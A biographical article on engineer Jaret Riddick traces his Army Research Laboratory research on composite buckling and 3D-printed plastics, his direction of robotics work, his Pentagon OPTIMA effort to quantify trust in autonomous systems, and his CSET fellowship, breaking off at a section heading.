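# Jaret Riddick: his career in Army research, Pentagon autonomy policy and at Georgetown's CSET

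## Who is Jaret Riddick, and which posts has he held?

Jaret C. Riddick is an American engineer who spent nearly twenty years at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory (ARL). He then became the Pentagon's senior official for research on autonomy, the ability of a machine such as a drone or ground robot to carry out a task without a person directing each step. After leaving government, he became a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization, but he no longer holds that post.

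### The institutions

ARL is the Army's central laboratory for basic and early applied research. It has its headquarters in Adelphi, Maryland, and seven locations across the country, according to the U.S. Army's *New director takes helm of Army’s research lab*. Nearly 3,000 people worked there in 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Army’s national research lab seeks DEI leader*. The laboratory's parent command was called the Research, Development and Engineering Command in 2018 and the Combat Capabilities Development Command, or DEVCOM, by 2021. Both names appear in biographies of Riddick, but they refer to the command above the same laboratory.

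Riddick ran one part of ARL, the Vehicle Technology Directorate (VTD) at Aberdeen Proving Ground, also in Maryland. When the Army announced his appointment in *Laboratory names vehicle technology director* (2018), VTD had 120 people, roughly one in twenty-five of the laboratory's employees. A profile on a conference site run by Defense News gives VTD's annual revenue as $40 million. Its researchers worked on propulsion and energy, the mechanics of air and ground vehicles, the "intelligence" that lets a vehicle act for itself, and logistics. Riddick told the Army's writers that VTD did high-risk fundamental research, while sister centers in Alabama and Michigan focused on developing and demonstrating hardware. Much of VTD's output was therefore knowledge that senior officials could use to decide which vehicles to develop and buy.

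The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or OUSD(R&E), is part of the headquarters of the Department of Defense (DoD), above the individual armed services. The DoD has also been called the Department of War since September 2025. The office sets research strategy for the whole department. Barbara McQuiston, who was then performing the under secretary's duties, told a Senate subcommittee in *Defense Innovation and Research* (2021) that the office also includes DARPA, the agency that funds the military's most speculative research.

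Riddick was the principal director for autonomy in OUSD(R&E), where each principal director oversees one field of technology. His duties included a department-wide roadmap and a review of autonomy work inside and outside the department, according to a DoD biography hosted by the University of Colorado. He reported to the Director of Defense Research and Engineering for Modernization. Jill Crisman held the parallel post for artificial intelligence in the same branch. The Department of War describes her job similarly, saying it included a roadmap for the department and coordinating work across its various parts.

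CSET has no official powers. Its staff write reports and try to get decision-makers to read them. In a letter to supporters about its work in 2022, CSET said it had testified before Senate and House committees and briefed dozens of policymakers. It also said the Federal Communications Commission had cited one of its papers when banning new sales of some communications equipment. At Congress's request, CSET staff also advised on provisions of the annual defense bills for fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

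Riddick's three posts were quite different kinds of job. A laboratory director has staff and a budget, and is responsible for the research produced. A principal director works largely through programs that other people run, so even a good roadmap achieves little if the Army, Navy and Air Force ignore it. A think-tank fellow can only publish and persuade. Each move took Riddick further from running research and closer to arguing about what it should be for.

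### Education

Riddick studied mechanical engineering at Howard University, where he earned his bachelor's degree, and then at North Carolina A&T State University, where he earned his master's. His doctorate, from Virginia Tech, is in engineering mechanics. Short accounts of him often omit the master's, but the Army's 2018 announcement, his DoD biography and his CSET staff page all include it. The first two add that he concentrated on the mechanics of materials. Howard and North Carolina A&T are historically Black universities, and the research capacity of such institutions became one of his main subjects at CSET.

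Only Riddick's doctorate has a firm year, 2001. His dissertation, *Prebuckling, Buckling, and Postbuckling Response of Segmented Circular Composite Cylinders* (Riddick, 2001), studied how fiber-reinforced cylinders modeled on an aircraft fuselage buckle under load. A second library catalogue dates the same work to 2014. That can't be the year of the degree, because the catalogue entry links to the original thesis file at Virginia Tech, whose identifier contains the date 6 December 2001, and by 2014 he had been at ARL for twelve years. The later date may be when the university moved the file to a new online archive.

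### Posts and dates

Riddick joined ARL in 2002, in a part of its Mechanics Division that worked at NASA's Langley Research Center. In 2012 the laboratory put him in charge of its Structural Integrity and Durability Team at Aberdeen. The Army's announcement and the Defense News profile both give these years, but whole sentences in the two are nearly identical, so they amount to one source.

Few dates are available for Riddick's posts after 2012. He spent two periods on loan to Pentagon offices, and the Defense News profile is the most useful guide to their order. He was first deputy director of the air systems portfolio in the office of the Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology. He then moved to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics (AT&L), which oversaw the department's equipment purchases. He worked there as a staff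 specialist, mainly on Army-style trucks and other wheeled vehicles, and the DoD also made him its interim coordinator for policy on unmanned systems. He then returned to ARL as acting chief of the Mechanics Division. He probably held all these posts between 2012 and early 2018. He received an award from the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2017, which would fit an AT&L assignment ending around then, but the Army does not connect the two.

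The Army announced his appointment as VTD director on 23 February 2018, but he may have started a little earlier. The official photograph by Jhi Scott (2018), in *Army Research Laboratory names new vehicle technology director*, dates from 26 January, and its caption describes Riddick as already leading the directorate. However, someone could have written the caption as late as 13 March, when the military's image service posted the picture, so it doesn't establish that he started before the February announcement.

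At some point in the next three years, he moved from VTD to a laboratory-wide job as ARL's Director of Strategic Initiatives. He still had that title on 8 June 2021, when the Army quoted him in an article about the laboratory's search for a diversity officer. The DoD biography, dated 22 October 2021, lists him as Principal Director for Autonomy at the Pentagon, so he changed jobs between those dates. This is consistent with the biography's "nearly twenty years" at ARL, counting from 2002.

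Riddick made several public appearances as Principal Director in the summer of 2022 to promote a DoD project on trust in autonomous systems. A July notice about a summit on the project lists him under that title (NSIN, 2022). It came from the National Security Innovation Network, a DoD office that works with start-ups and universities. The office's notice about Defense Tech Week also lists him as Principal Director, speaking on 13 September (NSIN, 2022). The last firm date for his time in the post is 22 September 2022, when he spoke at an industry conference covered in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon may take a page out of Tesla’s playbook*.

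His start date at CSET is less certain. People often put it in 2022, which is possible only if he started in the last fourteen weeks of the year. CSET's letter about 2022 mentions 21 new staff members but doesn't name them, so it doesn't settle the question. The first firm date is 23 March 2023, when Riddick sat on a panel at a defense research summit in Virginia. GovCon Wire's *DOD R&D Components’ Search for Talent, Innovation Looking Beyond ‘Go-To Places’* identified him as a CSET senior fellow who had worked in government "until very recently". The article gives only the day, but the year appears in the organizer's announcement, the Potomac Officers Club's *9th Annual Defense Research and Development Summit*. CSET also listed the panel among its staff's appearances.

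Riddick's first article as a CSET fellow, written with his colleague Cole McFaul about the war in Ukraine, is dated March 2023 on his staff page and April in CSET's *2023 Annual Report*. Writing and editing a joint article takes some weeks, so he had probably arrived by February at the latest. Together with "very recently", this makes the turn of the year the most likely time for his arrival, with early 2023 at least as plausible as late 2022. It is safer to say only that he had joined "by March 2023".

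| Post | Firm dates | Evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate, Virginia Tech | 2001 | Catalogue record for Riddick's dissertation | Years of the bachelor's and master's |
| Researcher, ARL Mechanics Division | From 2002 | U.S. Army, February 2018 | Month |
| Leader, Structural Integrity and Durability Team, ARL | From 2012 | U.S. Army, February 2018 | End date |
| Deputy director, air systems portfolio, Army research and technology office | Before the AT&L assignment | Defense News profile | Both dates |
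| Staff specialist, AT&L; interim unmanned systems coordinator | Before the acting division post | Defense News profile | Both dates |
| Acting chief, Mechanics Division, ARL | Before February 2018 | U.S. Army, February 2018 | Both dates |
| Director, VTD | By 23 February 2018 | U.S. Army, February 2018 | Exact start; end date |
| Director of Strategic Initiatives, ARL | In post on 8 June 2021 | U.S. Army, June 2021 | Both dates |
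| Principal Director for Autonomy, OUSD(R&E) | By 22 October 2021; still in post on 22 September 2022 | DoD biography at the University of Colorado; DefenseScoop | Exact start; end date |
| Senior fellow, CSET | By 23 March 2023 | GovCon Wire | Exact start; departure date |

### Where the biographies disagree

Sources disagree most about Riddick's two Pentagon assignments before 2018. In 2018 the Army called the one at AT&L a "special duty assignment" and the one at the Army research office a "detail". The 2021 DoD biography lists both as details. A detail is a temporary assignment of a civil servant to another office, after which the person normally returns to their own post, as Riddick did. CSET describes his work in grander terms on its staff page, saying he served in "executive leadership roles" at ARL, in the Army research office and within AT&L.

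An event biography from the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defense contractors and officials, suggests how the wording may have changed. It describes "executive leadership roles" at ARL and, in a separate sentence, "leadership roles" in the two Pentagon offices. CSET's shorter version combines the two sentences, so "executive" applies to all three places. This looks more like the result of trimming than an attempt to inflate a résumé, but it leaves readers with the wrong idea.

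These accounts differ partly in emphasis. "Detail" describes the terms on which Riddick held a job and "leadership" describes what the job involved, so the deputy director of a portfolio could fairly claim both. "Executive" overstates the role of a staff specialist who supported a deputy director, even one with real responsibility for large vehicle programs. The DoD biography also puts the letters SSTM after Riddick's name, which stand for senior scientific technical manager, a grade for senior people in the defense laboratories. That grade is separate from the Senior Executive Service, whose members in the Army are the civilian counterparts of generals, according to the U.S. Army. The 2018 and 2021 versions are the ones to follow because they are closer to the events and more specific.

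Shortened biographies also obscure the order of events. The DoD version goes straight from AT&L to the VTD directorship, omitting his time as acting division chief. Riddick returned to ARL after his first two Pentagon jobs and ran VTD before he became Principal Director, but CSET's version could easily give the impression that he left the laboratory for a string of Pentagon jobs.

Some pages about Riddick are out of date. The Defense News profile appears under the heading of a 2025 conference but still lists him as director of VTD, a job he had left by June 2021, so the site must have reused old text. One Potomac Officers Club page lists him as currently at CSET, and another as currently at VTD. His author pages at DefenseScoop and Defense One, news sites that ran his opinion pieces, still introduce him as a CSET senior fellow. The copy of the DefenseScoop page is from July 2026.

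CSET, his former employer, is the better authority on that last point, and it now writes that he "was" a senior fellow. The newest piece of his work on its page is from July 2025. That date doesn't show when he left, because an article can come out after its author leaves and a center can take months to update a staff page.

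## What did he research and lead at the Army Research Laboratory?

Riddick trained as a specialist in how structures fail. His early publications are about how cylinders crumple and plastic parts break. He began working on robots later, once he was directing other people's research.

### The dissertation

A thin-walled cylinder compressed from both ends shortens slightly but keeps its shape until the load reaches a critical value. It then buckles, which means its wall suddenly folds into dimples, as an empty drink can does when someone stands on it. Buckling can happen without the material breaking, and a buckled cylinder may still carry some load, so engineers also study the "postbuckling" stage. An aircraft fuselage is a thin-walled cylinder, and its designers need to know how much load it can take before its skin buckles.

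Riddick studied a cylindrical fuselage design that combines two laminates, which are stacks of thin fiber-reinforced layers. The angles of the fibers determine how stiff a laminate is in each direction. One laminate forms the top and bottom of the cylinder and the other forms the sides, so a designer can match each part of the wall to the loads it will carry. The drawback is that the parts respond differently when the whole cylinder is loaded.

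He had already worked on the theory with Michael Hyer at Virginia Tech. In *Response of Segmented-Stiffness Composite Cylinders*, Hyer and Riddick calculated that parts of the wall shift around the circumference when the ends of such a cylinder move together, mainly because the laminates have different Poisson's ratios, so they bulge sideways by different amounts under compression. Internal pressure, like that in an airliner's cabin, produces a similar shift, but because some laminates stretch more easily than others. Hyer and Riddick (1999) published the pressure analysis in the journal *Composite Structures* as *Internal pressure loading of segmented-stiffness composite cylinders*.

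For his dissertation, Riddick compared calculations with tests on small cylinders with a radius of 5 inches. The cylinders were formed on a mandrel, a solid core, with neighboring segments overlapping by half an inch. One type was stiffer along its length and the other around its circumference. His calculations used finite-element models, which divide a structure into many small pieces and calculate how each one deforms and pushes on its neighbors.

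The models predicted the cylinders' behavior well up to the point of buckling. Strain gauges and displacement sensors confirmed the predicted shift around the circumference. Optical images of the circumferentially stiff cylinder showed its sides wrinkling as the load neared the critical value, which the model had also predicted.

Riddick calculated the buckling load in four ways and got similar answers, but the real cylinders buckled at lower loads. The axially stiff cylinder formed the predicted dimples at its top and bottom, at a load 12 percent below the prediction. The circumferentially stiff one formed something like the predicted rings of dimples, at a load 31 percent below the prediction.

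The cylinders' shape was one possible cause, since no real cylinder is perfectly round and small flaws can make a thin shell buckle early. Riddick measured his specimens and used their actual shapes in the models, but this had little effect on the results for the circumferentially stiff cylinder. For the axially stiff cylinder, it changed the transition into postbuckling but hardly changed the deformation that followed.

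The remaining explanation was that the laminate had broken, which the models didn't allow for. Riddick concluded that this definitely explained the error for the circumferentially stiff cylinder. Its material had started to fail while the cylinder was still responding normally to the load, and the failure set off the buckling. He was less sure about the axially stiff cylinder, but thought breakage might explain its error too. The close agreement among his four methods therefore didn't mean they were accurate.

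### 3D-printed parts

Riddick began his ARL career at NASA Langley in Hampton, Virginia. A round of military base closures later moved the Vehicle Technology Directorate from Hampton and Cleveland to Aberdeen (McNally, 2016, *Vehicle Technology Directorate prepares for leadership transition*). There, Riddick later led a team that worked on lightweight, reliable and adaptive structures for vehicles. By 2018 he had published more than 50 journal articles and conference papers, according to the U.S. Army.

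His best-documented work from these years is on 3D printing. In April 2012, Riddick and five colleagues presented a paper in Honolulu on how printing choices affect the failure of ABS, the hard plastic used in Lego bricks. They used fused deposition modeling, in which a printer lays down a thread of melted plastic, line by line and layer by layer. *Dynamic Evaluation of Acrylonitrile Butadiene Styrene Subjected to High-Strain-Rate Compressive Loads* (Peterson, Habtour and colleagues, 2014) contains the main strength figures. Riddick was one of the six co-authors of this report from ARL and Howard University.

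The figures below are tensile strengths in megapascals (MPa), a measure of the pull a test bar withstands before it breaks. A "horizontal" bar lies flat during printing, a "side" bar lies on its edge and a "vertical" bar stands upright. The angle is the direction of the plastic threads within each layer. In a flat bar, threads at 0° run along the bar, in line with the pull, and threads at 90° run across it.

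| Position during printing | 0° | 90° | Alternating 0° and 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 32.60 | 15.26 | 25.69 |
| Side | 34.17 | 24.24 | 29.11 |
| Vertical | 4.57 | 15.30 | 8.56 |

A horizontal bar at 0° was about seven times as strong as a vertical one at 0°, although both were the same plastic. This is because a printed part is a bundle of threads stuck together. When the threads run in line with the pull, they have to snap for the bar to break. In an upright bar, every layer lies across the pull, so the bar can break at the joints between layers, which are weaker than the threads.

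This can't be the whole explanation, because the upright bar was more than three times as strong at 90° as at 0°, even though the layers lay across the pull in both cases.

Stiffness varied much less than strength. The vertical bar at 0° was only about 9 percent less stiff than the horizontal one, so an engineer who checked a part by bending it slightly could miss a difference in strength. Someone printing a replacement bracket needs to know the direction of the load before deciding how to orient the part for printing.

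The text of the 2014 report gives 32.60 MPa as the highest strength, but its table lists 34.17 MPa for the side build. The table's caption also cites a handbook published in 2000, whereas the text attributes the 32.60 figure to Riddick's 2012 paper. The caption probably has the wrong reference number, since the handbook comes directly after that paper in the list of references.

In their own experiments in the summer of 2013, Peterson and colleagues tested how printed ABS plastic responds to sudden impacts. They printed cylinders 8 mm long and 8 mm across, then crushed them with a split-Hopkinson pressure bar. In this device, a gas gun fires one metal bar into another, sending a shock wave through the specimen and into a third bar. Gauges record the waves, from which researchers calculate the forces and deformation. A camera filmed the specimens at 124,000 frames per second.

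At impact speeds of about 4 meters per second, cylinders shortened, partly sprang back and shortened again. They ended up very slightly taller than they began, at 8.11 mm on average. At about 16 meters per second, other cylinders collapsed in one go, broke and ended up at 4.07 mm. Peterson and colleagues thought the repeated springing might come from the ring of plastic that the printer puts around each layer, which could store and release energy like a spring until it gives way.

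The team hoped to use this behavior in structures that absorb energy. The idea was reasonable, but they hadn't tested cylinders without the ring and left that for future work. The effect also faded as the impacts became harder, which would limit its value as protection. Some of the team's own test bars broke at only 3.4 MPa, below every figure in the table, and the team didn't explain why.

Riddick was still talking about 3D-printed parts as VTD director. In *US Army discovers a way to monitor performance of 3D printed parts*, an Assembly article from the COVID-19 period, he described them as a stop-gap for urgent needs. Soldiers far from a supply depot might fit one to finish a mission they would otherwise have to abandon. His laboratory studied how to monitor such a part's performance in use, which is useful because its strength depends heavily on how it was printed.

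### Two assignments in Washington

In the first of his two Pentagon assignments, Riddick helped oversee aircraft research as deputy director of the Army's Air Systems Portfolio. The biographies give no details of the programs or the results of his work.

In his second assignment, at the DoD's acquisition office, Riddick was the main coordinator of oversight for tactical wheeled vehicles, the trucks that move troops and supplies. The largest program named in the biographies is the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored truck meant to replace many of the military's Humvees. The program was worth $6 billion, according to Defense News' *Dr. Jaret C. Riddick*. Riddick helped senior officials keep track of this program and others like it, but he didn't run it.

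During the same assignment, he served as interim unmanned systems coordinator, the earliest post in his biographies that deals specifically with autonomy. He took charge of autonomy at the Pentagon several years later. How long he was interim coordinator and whether he wrote any policy in that role are unknown.

In May 2025 the Army decided to stop buying Humvees and Joint Light Tactical Vehicles, Breaking Defense reported in *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*.

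### Running the Vehicle Technology Directorate

Riddick took over VTD in early 2018. Mark Valco had led the directorate for five and a half years before stepping down in May 2016, and Keith Morgan, a military officer, then filled in for a time.

One of his first announced projects was a Center for UAS Propulsion at Aberdeen. UAS stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones. Riddick told the U.S. Army that engine and motor failures were a leading cause of the early loss of Army drones. The center would work on hybrid-electric systems that could burn several kinds of fuel and run silently for long periods. The Army expected to open it within months and said no other government agency or company would have comparable facilities. It's unclear whether it ever opened. The DoD biography hosted by the University of Colorado covers Riddick's achievements at VTD but doesn't mention the center.

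The fullest account of Riddick's plans is *Army Robots Prepare to Go to School*, an interview with *Signal*, the magazine of AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and electronics. The online copy has no date, but the article appears in the contents of the December 2018 issue. That date fits Riddick's statement in the interview that a major robotics demonstration would take place "next year", as it was held in October 2019.

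Army robots at the time were mostly remote-controlled. Riddick wanted to turn them from "tools to teammates", by which he meant robots that could move through rough terrain alongside soldiers, at the soldiers' pace. A robot might carry supplies, scout ahead or go first into danger. It would also detect its human teammates' state and adjust its behavior to suit them. He expected robots to gain independence in steps, with the more ambitious uses arriving between 2035 and 2050.

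Riddick said the AI of 2018 depended on large collections of data and good connections to them, which soldiers in battle would often lack. Any data they did have might be sparse and unreliable. "The challenges around intelligence in a complex military environment are extreme," he said. The Army couldn't count on commercial companies to solve these problems, he added, unless military research pushed them to. Supplying power would also be difficult, because an army with many robots would need far more energy at the front.

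In his one short-term forecast, Riddick said that legged robots might begin to appear in three to five years, or between late 2021 and late 2023, as part of the Army's program for new combat vehicles. He thought they could follow soldiers into places where wheels and tracks struggle. In April 2025, ARL was still doing field research with a four-legged robot, according to the U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025). The forecast seems to have been too optimistic, although Riddick had said only "might".

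The 2019 demonstration in Pittsburgh marked the end of the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance, a ten-year research partnership between ARL, companies such as General Dynamics, and universities including Carnegie Mellon and MIT. Its manager, Stuart Young, described the main change much as Riddick did. Earlier robots could measure the world around them but didn't understand it, and the alliance had tried to give them concepts that people also use, so that soldiers could predict what a robot would do. In the U.S. Army's *Army advances robotics research* (2019), Riddick said his pride was "beyond words". But ARL had launched the effort in 2009, nine years before he became director, so most of the credit belongs to others, and the idea of the robot as a teammate was probably not his alone either.

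### Graces Quarters

The robotics site at Graces Quarters is easier to link to Riddick, who led VTD in setting it up, according to his DoD biography. The *Signal* article had already raised the possibility of a robotic proving ground. Graces Quarters, a former munitions test site, is a peninsula near Baltimore that belongs to Aberdeen Proving Ground. ARL's Robotics Research Collaboration Campus takes up about 200 of its roughly 700 acres and opened in the summer of 2020, according to the U.S. Army's *Tech demos to provide better glimpse of reality for Soldiers, scientists* (2021).

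Martin (2021) reported in *Army Researchers Begin Field Testing of New Robotics Tech in Maryland* that until then, the Army had mostly tested such technology in simulations. The new campus had thick woods, uneven ground, water and an area for practicing operations in towns. Fallen branches and dense shrubs are a good test of a self-driving vehicle because it must decide what it can push through. In February 2021, soldiers visited to watch vehicles drive themselves through the woods. The Army also reported a test on snow, apparently the first time one of the laboratory's vehicles had crossed it without a driver.

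The site also helped with the shortage of data that Riddick had described. Jeffrey Westrich, who managed the campus, said researchers could label a vehicle's data after each test and use it to train the software. The vehicle should then do better on its next run. This gave ARL realistic examples that a simulator couldn't, although data from one Maryland woodland wouldn't prepare a robot for a desert or a bombed city.

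The latest evidence of the campus is a link to its web page in ARL's April 2025 account of its robotics work. The link suggests the site was still in use, but not how much testing took place there. ARL said at the time that its vehicles could drive themselves through dense vegetation at "operational speeds", but didn't give a figure.

### What became of the Robotic Combat Vehicle

In the *Signal* interview, Riddick pointed to a robotic combat vehicle as the main near-term use for large ground robots. The Army wanted such vehicles to scout ahead of crewed ones and protect their flanks. In 2019 it planned three sizes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The light version would weigh up to 10 tons, and the Army would accept losing it in combat. The heavy version would weigh up to 30 tons and survive as well as a crewed vehicle.

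The plan shrank over the next few years. The Army chose QinetiQ and Textron in January 2020 to build four light and four medium prototypes. By August 2023 it was concentrating on the light version and had put off the medium one. In 2024 it switched to a single design with a common chassis. In May 2025 it decided to stop development. Army officials objected to relying on one supplier and to paying almost $3 million for each vehicle.

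In August 2025, Breaking Defense reported that the Army still wanted ground robots but was looking for commercial vehicles costing less than $650,000 each, under a quarter of the earlier price. By July 2026 the Army had narrowed its priorities to clearing obstacles and minefields, delivering supplies, and firing weapons at long range, according to Breaking Defense's *Army selects four companies for new autonomous breaching program* (2026). In August it picked six companies to develop robots that would resupply frontline infantry, according to its announcement. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options*, from November 2026, lists the original combat vehicle as cancelled.

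Judging Riddick's directorate by this result would be unfair, because VTD did fundamental research and didn't build or buy the vehicle, and he had moved on well before the Army gave up. But one of the program's main weaknesses was in VTD's field. After the Army tested off-road driving software in June 2024, an official said that "industry is nowhere near where people think in terms of off-road autonomy". An Army-developed software package was also having problems. Riddick had been right in 2018 that companies wouldn't solve the problem quickly by themselves, but military research hadn't solved it in time either.

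Some of ARL's later work may yet reach soldiers through Overland AI, a Seattle company that was working with the laboratory on off-road driving in 2025. In 2026 the Army picked the company for both the obstacle-clearing program and the infantry resupply program. It is unclear how much of Overland AI's technology comes from its work with ARL.

### Director of Strategic Initiatives

Riddick's last post at ARL was Director of Strategic Initiatives, in which he moved from vehicles to working across the laboratory full time. As VTD director, he had already led a laboratory-wide effort to define "foundational research competencies", the broad areas of expertise that leaders would use to assign people, money and facilities.

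The DoD biography lists three responsibilities. He coordinated ARL's part in Project Convergence, a series of large Army experiments in linking sensors, weapons and command systems so that troops can find and strike targets faster. He also oversaw the introduction of ARL's Technical Business Strategy, which the biography doesn't describe, and set up the laboratory's Office for Diversity, Equity and Inclusion. The office was still looking for a leader in June 2021.

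## What did he do as the Pentagon's senior official for autonomy?

As Principal Director for Autonomy, Riddick tried to organize research the armed services were already doing on robots and drones. He is best known in the job for promoting the idea that engineers could measure trust in an autonomous machine much as they measure its speed or range.

### The job

The DoD biography on the University of Colorado site describes Riddick as the senior official for "unifying and advancing" the department's strategy on robotic and autonomous systems. His roadmap was supposed to be "mission-focused", which presumably meant starting with what troops needed to do and then working out what technology that required.

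His review of autonomy work also covered companies, universities and foreign countries. His biography lists "leading independent technical" as another duty but omits the noun that should follow, most likely "assessments" or "reviews". In such a review, people who don't run a program give senior officials a second opinion on whether its technology works.

As a coordinator, he could advise the Army that a robotic vehicle's software wasn't ready, but the Army decided whether to continue with it. His listed duties don't include approving weapons or deciding when troops could use them. David Honey, the deputy under secretary, said the office was "assisting the military services", according to NSIN. Riddick's staff may have been small, since a group photograph from his main event of 2022 shows only two other people from his office.

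### OPTIMA

Riddick's main project was Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy, or OPTIMA. He described it most fully on 22 September 2022 at a conference on uncrewed vehicles, which DefenseScoop covered.

Riddick began by redefining trust. He wanted to treat it as a product and "a quantifiable asset on the battlefield", whereas people usually think of it as a feeling that grows as they get used to a machine. He thought engineers could describe a machine's "state of trust" with a set of numbers, much as temperature and oil pressure describe the state of an engine.

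OPTIMA couldn't produce a single trust score for every machine, because the numbers would depend on the system and the mission. A drone that takes photographs and a truck that carries wounded soldiers fail in different ways, and a truck that is reliable on one route may be dangerous on another.

Engineers would then have to link the numbers to "operational effectiveness", meaning how well the machine helps a unit do its job. If they established that link, officials who buy equipment could use the numbers to check that they were "buying trusted autonomy". Small companies could sell ways of meeting or measuring the targets, and researchers would know what to improve.

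Riddick said OPTIMA was still in an "exploration phase". Once his team had found places where it could give buyers practical guidance, it would move on to standards that many programs could share.

Nine days earlier, at Defense Tech Week, he had said he wanted OPTIMA to be "not another mandate, but a value proposition", NSIN reported. This approach suited his position, because he had to persuade the services rather than give them orders. It also suited the market, since private investors had put more than $97 billion into mobility and autonomy start-ups in 2021, according to Honey's figures. But a company hoping to win a DoD contract might see little difference between a purchasing standard and a mandate.

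### Shadow mode

Riddick borrowed a testing method from Tesla, which calls it "shadow mode". New software runs in the background while a person or an older program drives. The new software receives the same information and determines what it would do, but it can't steer or brake. Developers compare its output with what the vehicle did.

In a hypothetical example, a soldier drives a supply truck that has self-driving software running in shadow mode. Over several weeks the truck meets 1,000 obstacles, 900 on dry tracks and 100 at streams. The software's choice differs from the driver's 40 times. Engineers study those cases and judge that 28 of the software's choices were acceptable, but 12 would have damaged or trapped the truck, two on dry tracks and ten at streams.

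The software made one bad choice in 450 on dry tracks and one in ten at streams, so the overall rate of 1.2 percent isn't very informative. A commander might accept the software for a dry route and refuse it for a wet one, which is why Riddick wanted metrics to depend on the mission. Testing for rare failures also takes a lot of driving. If a buyer demanded a rate below one in 100 at streams, the truck would need about 300 similar crossings in a row without a bad choice to show this with 95 percent confidence.

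Shadow mode also misses some failures. If engineers look only at disagreements, they won't notice when the driver and the software make the same mistake. And because the truck always follows the driver, engineers have to estimate what would have happened after the software's choice, or test it separately.

Riddick also imagined parts of a machine's software "dedicated to trust", made up of separate AIs that would "control trusted behavior". He wanted to build ethics into the machine's code too. In the truck example, a second program would monitor the self-driving software once it took over driving and stop it from entering a deep stream.

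This is quite different from shadow mode, in which the software controls nothing, so it can make mistakes safely and they provide useful data. A program that can overrule the driving software could stop a truck under fire or fail to stop it at the stream, so someone would have to establish that this program was trustworthy too. Tesla's practice, as Riddick described it, is evidence for the testing method but not for the controlling AIs.

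### The dispute over measuring trust

Riddick said he had "upset a lot of neuroscientists" and that many people had told him trust can't be measured. Others objected that trust has hundreds of definitions. He told both groups that he meant "operational trust" in "mission autonomy".

This narrows the question from what happens in a soldier's mind to whether a particular machine can do a particular job. That works well for the machine's side of the relationship, because engineers can count failures, but OPTIMA was also about the soldier's side. The agenda for its first summit, NSIN's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research & Technology* (2022), called for separate metrics for how people trust machines, how trustworthy the machines are, and how trust runs in both directions within a team. Counting the truck's errors wouldn't show whether a soldier would refuse to use it on dry tracks, where it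 does well, or send it through a stream because it had done well all week.

The claim that nobody can measure human trust is too strong, though. In the same month as Riddick's remarks, Krausman, Neubauer and colleagues (2022) published *Trust Measurement in Human-Autonomy Teams*, which describes a toolkit for measuring it. Army researchers later collected measures of trust from 114 soldiers and developed a survey for AI-enabled weapons. A survey alone can't show whether a soldier's trust is justified, but researchers can compare soldiers' answers with the machine's record.

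Riddick's answer on definitions is weaker. An engineering program can choose one definition out of hundreds, but in his reported remarks he names "operational trust" without defining it. In 2023, after he had left, experts still thought that defining a trustworthy AI system could be difficult, according to GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness*.

Other critics said that constant monitoring would slow autonomy down. Riddick "wholeheartedly" disagreed and pointed out that Tesla already ran AI in the background. That is a reasonable reply to the worry that the vehicle will react more slowly, provided it has enough computing power. But some officials and observers worried that the DoD would adopt AI more slowly than China and Russia. Agreeing on metrics, collecting data and reviewing disagreements all take time. Shadow mode might save some of that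 time by gathering data during ordinary use, but Riddick gave no evidence of how much.

### What OPTIMA produced

OPTIMA's first summit took place at Purdue University in Indiana on 28 and 29 June 2022. Purdue's *Summit on Trusted Autonomy Research and Technology (START)* lists 118 attendees: 68 academics, 23 people from the DoD, 12 from venture capital and 15 others. They produced more than 2,000 "thoughts and ideas" in three brainstorming sessions. The goal was a roadmap for several years of research and investment.

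Shreyas Sundaram, a Purdue engineer who helped organize the summit, was more explicit than Riddick about the need to quantify trust. He argued in Purdue University's *Purdue ICON hosts Summit on Trusted Autonomy with DoD* that people should be able to explain why they trust a machine and how they quantify that trust, not just say "I trust it".

No published set of OPTIMA metrics or finished roadmap has been found. The closest match is a 2023 conference paper, *Designing for Trust*, which cites Riddick's work on OPTIMA and describes a method to "begin to identify and develop metrics". By February 2025, its publisher had counted 101 downloads and no citations.

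Riddick's office also paid for work at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center that mostly advises the government on space. Tschan, O'Brien and Langford (2023), in *Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy (OPTIMA)*, described an early prototype for comparing a person's answers with a machine's. Both label a picture and mark the parts that led to their answer. In one example, the person identifies a collie, while the machine favors a Shetland sheepdog. A human coordinator can then check which part of the picture misled the machine and retrain it.

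The team also tried the prototype on drone detection and on a toy problem in which Little Red Riding Hood has to recognize the wolf. It was a sensible way to find out why a machine goes wrong. But the team was still working on "Level 0", which means no autonomy, so the prototype was far from a test of trust on a battlefield.

In June 2023 Kimberly Sablon, Riddick's successor, announced a pilot Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE), according to DefenseScoop's *Inside the DOD’s trusted AI and autonomy tech review* (2023). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute would lead it. "Calibrated" trust means that a soldier trusts a machine as much as its performance deserves. CaTE's task was to develop standard methods for measuring trust and providing evidence that systems work. This is close to what Riddick had wanted, but it's unclear whether CaTE grew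 directly out of OPTIMA.

The Department of Defense later published general guidance for testers in the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2026). It recommends evaluating a system repeatedly as its abilities grow, with "trusted mission capability" as the goal. Riddick had a similar aim, but that doesn't show that OPTIMA shaped the guidebook.

### Undersea autonomy

Riddick led "efforts to advance autonomy for undersea warfare with allied partners", according to his author biography at DefenseScoop. The biography doesn't name the allies or vehicles involved, or give any results.

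A connection between Riddick and AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is plausible but unconfirmed. His successor's office took part in AUKUS work on AI and autonomy, which Sablon (2025) listed among the office's international projects in *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*. The partnership's undersea group was working on AI and on launching and recovering small underwater drones through torpedo tubes, according to C4ISRNET's *AUKUS allies developing undersea capabilities they can field this year* (2024). But the group's American lead in 2024 was Dan Packer, a Navy official, and no evidence connects Riddick to the group.

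### The research center at Howard

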